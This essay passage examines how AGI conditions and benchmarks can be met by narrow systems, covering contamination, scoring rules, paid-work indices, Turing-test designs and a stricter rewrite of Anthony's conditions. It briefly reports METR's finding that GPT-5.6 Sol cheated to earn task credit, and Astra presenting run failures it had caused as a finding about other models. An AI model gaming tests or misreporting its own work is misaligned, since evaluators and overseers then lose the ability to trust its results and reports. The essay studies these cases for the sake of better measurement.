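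Newer models do better but still have trouble meeting this standard. In June 2026 Cognition released FrontierCode, which AI Beat (2026) describes as a test of whether a maintainer would merge the code. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours writing tasks for it. Claude Fable 5, which scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, scored 53.5% on FrontierCode's main set in the results OpenAI published with Astra. Astra scored 53.3%, even though OpenAI had given it a message asking for clean, mergeable code. The two tests also use different tasks, so stricter marking can't account for the whole difference. Still, it would be badly wrong to take 95% on SWE-bench Verified to mean that a model can do almost any programming job.

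### New versions of familiar questions

A more direct test for a narrow pass is to keep the kind of question the same and change the details. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote roughly 1,000 new problems to match a popular set of school arithmetic questions. The strongest models did almost as well on the new problems, but some families of models lost up to 8% in accuracy, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old set.

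In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues made harsher changes to problems from the same popular set. They varied the names and numbers, and in one version added a remark that sounded relevant but wasn't. For example, a problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and several models subtracted those five. Accuracy fell by as much as 65%, and by 17.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-preview. These models are old and the problems are easy. A model that can solve a new olympiad problem is much less likely to be misled by an irrelevant remark, so these results are now weak evidence about the leading systems.

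In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks and colleagues argue that exams for people can be short because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A student who can define a concept correctly can nearly always use it, so a few questions are enough. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, a model can answer those questions correctly without understanding the concept.

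"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. A model that had defined a concept correctly then had to recognise examples of it, produce one, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance, the average failure score was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. GPT-4o, for instance, explained correctly that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it could tell that the word didn't rhyme.

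All seven models came out before GPT-5, and the failure rates are probably much lower now. The argument about exams is less dated, and it is a reason to doubt the SAT condition in particular, because the SAT samples only a few problems on the assumption that the test taker is a student.

Astra, a current model, scored 100.0% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test based on known software vulnerabilities, but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI made from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed a limit on the number of turns. OpenAI built the new version because it was concerned that models had been exposed to the older material. It cautions that 100% may not be possible on the new version, so harder tasks could explain part of the drop. The models ranked in the same order on both versions, but their original scores greatly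 overstated how well they would do on the new one.

### Which successes count

A score also depends on what the testers accept as a success. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half of the time. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated by getting credit for a task in a way the task wasn't meant to allow. In June 2026, METR estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it handled those attempts another way.

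For the same model making the same attempts, the estimates range from a day and a half of work to nearly seven working weeks. METR didn't regard them as robust. If 100 hours had been a condition for AGI, whether Sol met it would have depended on the rule about cheating, much as Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness.

Rules about which tasks count can also affect a comparison of test scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model was used. Counting those nine as failures would lower Fable's score by about 7% of its value. Counting the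 fallback's work as Fable's could raise or lower the score, and would again require deciding what counts as one system.

### Test scores and paid work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer than any of these tests to Nilsson's idea of judging machines by the jobs they can do. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI system's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted.

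When the index first appeared, the best system scored 2.5%. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations that built the index, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% within eight months. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, or 51 and 50 projects.

Some of that rise came from the harness. The first systems had a budget of $30 per project. For the later tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also gave the systems up to 24 hours, a full desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result. This is a fair way to find out what a model can do, but it makes the 2.5% and 15.8% figures less comparable than they look.

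Astra's results show how far apart the scores of one model can be:

| Test | What it takes to score | GPT-6 Astra | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Success on older vulnerabilities | 100.0% | OpenAI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Correct answers to research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | OpenAI |
| Epoch's own work tasks | Items on a marking scheme for employees | 65% | Hong and colleagues |
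| FrontierCode Main | Code fit to merge | 53.3% | OpenAI |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Success on recent vulnerabilities | 39.0% | OpenAI |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole projects that a client would accept | 20.83% | Scale Labs |

The percentages aren't on a common scale, and a whole project is much harder to get right than one item on a marking scheme. The 65% comes from *We tried to automate Epoch*, in which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The researchers would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six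 newer and older models, including the two at the top of Epoch's combined index, met the standard for an employee.

Epoch's tasks are subject to a selection effect, though. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing such tasks is sensible for a benchmark that tracks what remains to be automated, but models will always fall short on a test that drops the tasks they can do.

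As with Barnett's list, a low score on the RLI is weak evidence that a model lacks general intelligence, because hardly anyone could design an engagement ring, animate an advertisement and draw up a floor plan to a professional standard. The index measures how much freelance work a system could take over, as intended.

A high score would also leave room for doubt. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a system could do nearly all of them and still be unable to replace a professional. The index leaves out work done directly with clients, which freelancers do a lot of.

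Checking real work is expensive, so it is tempting to have AI do it. The Center for AI Safety tried this with an automated judge adjusted to match human decisions on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture from an image generator, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to notice how crude it was. The judge still put the AI models in nearly the right order, so its scores, like ExploitBench's, were useful for ranking models but not for measuring their absolute performance.

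### Narrow or merely uneven

A narrow system and an uneven general one can have very similar scores. Both might solve hard mathematics and fail at floor plans. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls the second kind "jagged AGI", and Mollick claims that Fable 5.2 has broad ability with gaps. We can distinguish the two kinds with some other evidence, but not with a high average score or a list of failures.

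The most direct test would be to train one of two copies of a model for the conditions, then compare both on tasks that neither had practised. Only developers can easily do this. If the trained copy also did better on the unpractised tasks, the training would have improved a general ability. An improvement limited to the conditions would mean that the training had produced only a narrow ability to pass them, whatever other abilities both copies had. The factor studies can't replace this experiment, because they compare finished models and can't separate the effect of one kind of training from everything else that made a model better.

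Outsiders can write new questions of the same kind after a model's training has ended and measure how much of its advantage remains. If Astra had only memorised ExploitBench, its score on the recent vulnerabilities should have dropped to about the level of other models. It dropped a long way, but was still more than three times Sol's under the more generous limit. Much of Astra's improvement was therefore apparently real, although its perfect score was misleading.

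Unusual tasks are also informative, especially ones that no developer would have thought to train for. Epoch suggested finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something odd and checking whether it follows the general component, but nobody outside the laboratories knows what a model has seen. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions, so the model read the code of two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights and the knob, and wrote six games. One success that he chose himself doesn't prove much, but a few hundred similar tasks, chosen by people who want the model to fail, would be better evidence of general ability than another point on a well-known benchmark.

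A model's response to correction also helps show why it failed. If a short instruction or a round of criticism is enough to fix the work, the model had most of the ability and didn't use it. METR expects this of many of the rejected code changes, and the critic agent improved results on the RLI. If the model repeats the mistake after an explanation, or can correct only the case it was shown, it probably lacks the ability.

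On this evidence, the leading models of late 2026 look uneven rather than narrow. They keep a good part of their advantage on new material and can do useful work in many fields without a developer preparing them for each job. But developers trained these models for a wide range of uses, so this judgement can't be extended to a system trained to meet Anthony's four conditions, which would need its own tests.

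## How to word conditions so that a narrow system fails them

Someone who writes conditions for AGI could build such tests in from the start, as Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* tries to do. By its criteria, a good milestone is clearly defined, easy to evaluate and tied to a real effect on the world. It measures the ability people care about rather than a convenient proxy, such as a bar exam for the ability to practise law. It also leaves no room for "degenerate solutions". For example, a simple program called Racter wrote the 1984 book *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*. The book would have met the condition that an AI publish a work of fiction, but people were interested in it only because a computer had written it.

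The blogger then found flaws in nearly every milestone on the new list. Only two seemed sound: acing the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, and doing the laundry in a house that the robot's developers had never seen. The Putnam now looks like a weak sign of generality, since GPT-6 Astra solves research-level mathematics problems but fails four out of five freelance projects. Wording alone probably can't ensure that every system that meets a condition is generally intelligent. It can make a narrow system much less likely to pass, though every way of doing that has a drawback.

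### Limits on training data

An obvious way to stop developers from training for a test is to forbid it. Anthony's question on Metaculus once did this for the SAT by allowing fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. People were still quoting that limit in about 2024, but a copy of the question from March 2026 no longer has it. It may already have been removed by January 2026, when fergusq complained that models had very likely seen most of the old exams and didn't mention any limit. Metaculus's reason for the change isn't clear, but the limit was nearly impossible to enforce.

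Developers rarely publish their training data, which can run to trillions of words from the web. Even a developer who wanted to comply would have trouble counting the exams in its data. A search for an exam's text would miss a scanned copy, a translation, or a forum thread where a student had retyped three questions, and it isn't obvious how many such threads add up to one exam. A developer who starts from another company's model may have no way to search that model's training data at all. Spot checks by an outsider wouldn't help much. If the data contained twelve SAT exams, each in a single document, an auditor who read a random 1% of all documents would have an 89% chance (0.99¹²) of finding none of them.

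Developers also had no reason to remove SAT questions from their training data. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet that every current language model had been trained on some, and that nobody would bother to take them out just to meet Metaculus's conditions.

The limit would also have excluded the wrong systems. A model that became broadly capable by training on most of the web would probably have broken it by accident, while a narrow model trained only on a hundred thousand imitation problems would have complied.

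### Questions newer than the system

If the examiners write the questions after the developer has finished the system, the answers can't be in its training data. Checking those dates is much easier than checking the training data itself.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, used a rule like this when they compared predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. According to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI "built before the IMO" would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and an 8% chance that one would win a gold medal. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of an AI meeting a similar challenge. The phrase "built before" needs care, because a company could finish its model in June and then write new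 instructions and answer-checking software in July. A stricter rule would freeze those as well as the model.

New questions are scarce, and one year's set can be a poor measure. The IMO has only six problems, usually two easy, two medium and two hard, and testers can't get more from the same contest. In 2025 only one was hard. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives this as the main reason for learning so little from that year's results.

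Writing harder questions doesn't remove the difficulty. A group of mathematicians set up First Proof, a series of research-level problems, in response to AI companies' regular use of advanced mathematics as a benchmark. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that in the second batch the best model got "six or seven" of the ten problems basically right. If seven had been the pass mark for AGI, the experts who marked the proofs would have disagreed about whether the model had achieved it.

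A date rule also doesn't stop developers from training a system for the *type* of question. They can train it on decades of old olympiad problems, and the new ones will be fairly similar. To prevent that, the examiners have to be free to choose the kind of task too.

### Examiners who choose the task

AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng proposed the Turing-AGI Test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) to match what the public means by AGI. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it beforehand. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls while giving it feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

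Ng objects that benchmark questions are fixed in advance, so AI teams tune their models to them, at least indirectly. If a judge can pick any job, teams have no specific task to tune for. The training period also tests whether the candidate can learn, which three of Anthony's four conditions don't.

But one judge tests only one job, so a system built for call centres would pass if the judge happened to choose one. A system prepared for a fifth of the jobs that judges tend to think of would pass one trial 20% of the time, but it would pass three trials with independently chosen jobs less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). Ng's proposal doesn't specify how many jobs a machine must do, and that number matters more than anything else in the proposal. Each extra job takes several days and requires a skilled professional for comparison. The professional standard is also high, because a system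 as versatile as an ordinary adult might learn every job and still fail by being mediocre at all of them.

A test only needs to be new enough that nobody could have prepared the system for the particular job it sets. A reader of *The Batch*, Ng's newsletter, asked whether any test that people design can be novel enough to keep a system from relying on known patterns. Probably none can, but that is a strange thing to demand, since even a new call-centre operator relies on years of talking to people.

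Conversation is an easier way to get the same freedom. The Loebner Prize, Anthony's standard for the Turing test, shows how much this freedom matters. In 2018 the organisers chose the finalists with twenty prepared questions and no follow-ups. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, written before GPT-5 came out, contains the guess that a suitably fine-tuned GPT-4 would have been indistinguishable from a person on those questions. In the finals, though, a judge can keep asking about any weak point they notice, and the same post describes a huge gap between the chatbots of the time and a silver medal.

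Barnett tried to specify such a judge exactly in the Metaculus question on a long, informed, adversarial Turing test, which opened on 19 July 2022. His definitions are:

- Long: the system communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- Informed: every judge, and every human whom the system competes against, has an expert understanding of current AI and the ways it fails.
- Adversarial: the judges try in good faith to unmask the machine, and the humans try in good faith to show that they are human.
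- Pass: at least half of the judges rate the system as more human than at least 20% of the humans.

The first three definitions rule out most of the shortcuts in the five-minute tests. A system can't rely on small talk for two hours with an expert who is looking for a machine. The human participants will also help the judge, whereas an ordinary participant who answers in monosyllables makes the machine easier to mistake for a human.

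The pass mark is lenient, however. With five humans and one machine, the machine passes if half of the judges don't rank it last. A judge guessing at random would rank it last one time in six, so the machine can pass even if judges identify it at three times the rate of chance. With a single human, the same wording requires the judges to do no better than chance. An organiser can therefore make the test easier by inviting more people.

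The oldest of these attempts is a $20,000 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who doesn't. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three humans by text for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial. The judges mustn't know the humans, even by reputation, and every candidate may invent a life story.

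The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three humans. Without the ranking requirement, a computer could pass because generous judges labeled everyone human, even if every judge considered it the least human of the four.

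Kurzweil requires at least three trials in a session but doesn't specify how many the computer must pass. If we ignore the ranking, a weak computer with a 30% chance of fooling each judge has a 22% chance of passing a trial by fooling at least two of the three judges. It would pass a three-trial session 52% of the time if one successful trial were enough, and 1% of the time if it had to succeed in all three. The committee that writes the detailed procedure will presumably settle this, but the outcome of any bet made today depends partly on what it decides.

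The two sets of rules also differ on who may judge. The bet lets the committee choose judges who know nothing about AI, while Barnett insists on experts. Rathi, Bergen and Jones point out in *Judging the Judges* that a Turing test also tests the judge, because its merit depends on how well the judge can tell people from machines. Barnett's requirement is therefore probably the most valuable part of his wording, but it is also the part most likely to stop anyone from holding the test, because he needs experts both as judges and as human contestants.

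### More abilities on the list

Someone who wants fixed criteria can make the list longer instead. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI Score".

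| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

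In two years, scores in mathematics rose from 4% to full marks, while scores for storing new memories stayed at zero. An exam-based list like Anthony's would have shown the improvement in mathematics but not the lack of memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately because a system can solve a broader task through "compensatory strategies", using a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that can take in hundreds of pages at once can appear to remember everything you told it this morning by rereading it, but only while the text fits within that limit.

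The total score can hide the same gap. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage would score 90%, and people could call it nine-tenths of an AGI, although it would have to relearn its job every day. The definition avoids this by requiring a score of 100% for AGI. But requiring full marks in every ability is harsh. A deaf professor would lose most of the points for auditory processing, and anyone who can't keep a beat would lose some, without being less generally intelligent.

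A more basic concern is that the list comes from studies of people, and nobody has shown that a machine's abilities are grouped in the same way. A developer might train a system to repeat strings of digits, for example, without improving the rest of its working memory. Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework, which also divides general intelligence into separate mental abilities, has the same problem.

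Hendrycks and colleagues partly solve this problem because their definition specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed dataset, so anyone can write new examples and mark them by hand. That makes it harder to train for than MMLU, the fixed set of questions by Hendrycks that Barnett put on his list. But two honest testers can arrive at different scores, which is tolerable when diagnosing a system but makes it harder to settle a bet.

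### Judges who rule by purpose

However long the list is, a developer may find an unforeseen gap in it. Judges can close the gap afterwards if they are allowed to rule on the purpose of the conditions as well as their wording. Metaculus gives a panel some of that discretion if a claim is disputed. The creator of the "weak AGI" market on Manifold relied entirely on discretion. He would resolve the market as "yes" if he believed that a system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. He conceded that this was vague and promised to use common sense.

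This made the market a poor forecast. Its creator expected a weak AGI by the deadline but bet "no" because he doubted that the experts would recognise it. Another trader refused to bet on such terms, and compared asking industry experts to asking car salesmen how good the car is. At one point the market stood at 29%. Traders could have reached that figure by thinking a qualifying system was 58% likely and had a 50% chance of being recognised, or by being sure of recognition and thinking the system only 29% likely. A reader who wants to know when AGI will arrive can't tell which they believed.

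The Kurzweil–Kapor rules are a reasonable compromise. Each man names one member of the committee, and those two choose a third with a middle position, whereas Anthony picks both experts who would vote with him. The rules can change only on a few stated grounds, including a conflict with Turing's intent of detecting human-level intelligence. A rule that defeats the test's purpose can therefore be changed, but neither side can appeal to that purpose whenever the result is inconvenient. Kurzweil has so far not claimed an early win. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he didn't accept the chatbot Eugene Goostman and expected a long period of dubious claims.

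Administrators can also announce how they interpret a vague condition before anyone claims to have met it. Metaculus's administrators did this for the Turing test in a comment. Transcripts showed that Loebner judges had asked the programs Winograd questions, so the administrators interpreted the "silver" condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Under that interpretation, GPT-4.5's success with students and paid participants wouldn't count. Putting the interpretation in the condition itself would have been better, since many forecasters presumably never saw the comment.

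The cleanest solution may be to ask separately whether a system meets the conditions as written and whether a panel considers it general. The Manifold market on whether Barnett's list is too weak already works this way, although one person judges instead of a panel. Forecasters know how the first question will be judged, and the difference between the two forecasts shows how likely they think it is that a narrow system will meet the conditions.

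### When a general system fails

Every change so far makes the conditions harder to meet, and some general systems will fail them too. This problem is worst in the Turing test. Many language models refuse, in a recognisable tone, to explain how to make a chemical weapon, so a judge who asks about it can identify the machine in one question, however intelligent it is. A judge can also ask something that few people would know. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the Loebner bronze medal in 2018, gave the example of the population of Norway. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* quotes him as saying that the exact figure isn't a humanlike answer, while "no idea" is humanlike but "neither intelligent or useful".

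One trader in Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on high-quality Turing tests, argued that Kurzweil should lose his bet with Kapor under the letter of its terms, because no company will train a system to lie as thoroughly as the test requires. That seems too strong, because a short persona prompt was enough to make GPT-4.5 pretend to be a young person. Still, a system that lies consistently to experts for two hours is a different product from a helpful assistant, and few customers would want it.

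The same trader defended the bias against machines as intentional, arguing that imitating a person takes more than intelligence, so a machine that manages it leaves no doubt about its intelligence. This is a good argument for treating the test as a *sufficient* condition, but it doesn't justify reading a failure, or the lack of a pass, as evidence that AGI hasn't arrived.

Physical tasks cause a similar problem. Barnett's model car task excludes any system without robotic hands, as would the laundry task. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Whether to include physical tasks depends on the purpose. They matter to someone forecasting the end of manual work, but someone worried about automated research can leave them out.

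A general system can also fail because nobody tests it. One trader in the Manifold market asked when the tests would happen, and another replied that none seemed to be planned. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, has provided for a final session in 2029, but a system that could have passed in 2027 might not be tested until then.

Stricter wording can make a pass stronger evidence that a system is general but a failure weaker evidence that it is narrow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that general systems meet an old condition 90% of the time and narrow ones 30%, and that a tighter version lowers these rates to 80% and 10%. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is general by eight instead of three, but a failure divides them by only 4.5 (0.9 / 0.2) instead of seven (0.7 / 0.1). Whoever sets the condition has to decide whether it would be worse to pass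 a narrow system or to fail a general one.

### Anthony's four conditions, rewritten

In a stricter version of Anthony's list, the developer would submit one complete system, including its harness and instructions, and couldn't change it afterwards. Examiners with no stake in the result would then prepare all the material. The system would have to do the following:

- Conversation: ten judges who know how AI fails each spend two hours questioning the system and three college-educated adults by text. The judges know which is the machine, and look for ordinary questions that it gets wrong. Markers who don't know who wrote which answer grade them all. With at least eight of the judges, the system must do as well as the middle adult.
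- Pronouns: the system answers 200 new pairs of Winograd sentences that people find easy. A pair counts only if both answers are right. The system must get 90% of the pairs and answer a follow-up question about each situation.
- Exams: the system sits a new mathematics paper at the level of the SAT, plus papers in three other school subjects that the examiners draw by lot from a long list. It sees only images of the pages. On each paper it must match the middle student.
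- Games: the system learns three new video games of different kinds from the screen and the standard controls. It gets twice the playing time that a typical adult beginner needs to finish each one.

| Condition | Shortcut it blocks | Shortcut that remains | Capable systems it might exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Personas, small talk and lenient judges | Practice on the questions that experts like to ask machines | A system with one odd blind spot that all the judges know about |
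| Pronouns | Memorised answers, and word associations that favour the same noun in both sentences | Practice on tens of thousands of similar sentences | Systems that work only in another language |
| Exams | Memorised SAT papers and preparation for mathematics alone | A general knack for school exams | Systems that can't read images |
| Games | Imitations of a known game, and maps from old guides | Practice on thousands of other games | Systems that think well but too slowly to time a jump |

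The machine no longer has to pretend to be human, so it isn't penalized for knowing the population of Norway. This makes the conversation closer to Anthony's own parity test from 2016, with easier questions, than to a Turing test. The examiners would also rule out dangerous topics beforehand, because a system that could decline any question without losing marks would decline the hard ones. Having to satisfy eight judges reduces the role of luck. A system with an even chance of satisfying each judge would pass about 5% of the time, compared with 69% for a program that reduced four Loebner judges to guessing. A system with a 90% chance of satisfying each judge would pass 93% of the time. The new version still isn't completely fair, because experts will search for the machine's blind spots but not the adults', and people have them too, as optical illusions show.

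Scoring the pronouns in pairs lowers the score a system can expect by guessing from 50% to 25%. Ernest Davis wrote three pairs an hour, and at that rate 200 pairs would take about 67 hours. The pronoun test is still the weakest of the four conditions, and someone who wanted a shorter list could drop it, because a judge can ask the same kind of question in the conversation, such as one about a parade permit.

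The exam standard drops from the 75th percentile to the median student, which fits Anthony's remark that a typical graduate could do all of this easily. Drawing the subject at random makes up for the lower mark, because preparing a system for a hundred subjects instead of one would mean giving it a school education.

The games condition still allows practice on other games because there is no good way to forbid it. The new games only have to differ enough from the old ones that a system can't learn the solution by practicing. That is hard to guarantee, and each game is useless for later tests once its details are public.

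The unified clause matters less in this version, and read strictly it might now exclude ordinary products. According to Scientific American (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 Pro is really several models, some of which check and criticise the work of another. A rule that the whole system must stay the same in every test would permit those checkers. It would also permit four specialist systems with a switchboard to choose between them, but they would be little use to a developer who doesn't know which subjects or games the tests will cover.

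These changes would mean dropping Anthony's provision that the developers' own statement can be enough, because developers can't credibly promise that a system will pass tests nobody has written yet. Somebody would have to run the tests and pay the judges, the markers and the people who make the games.
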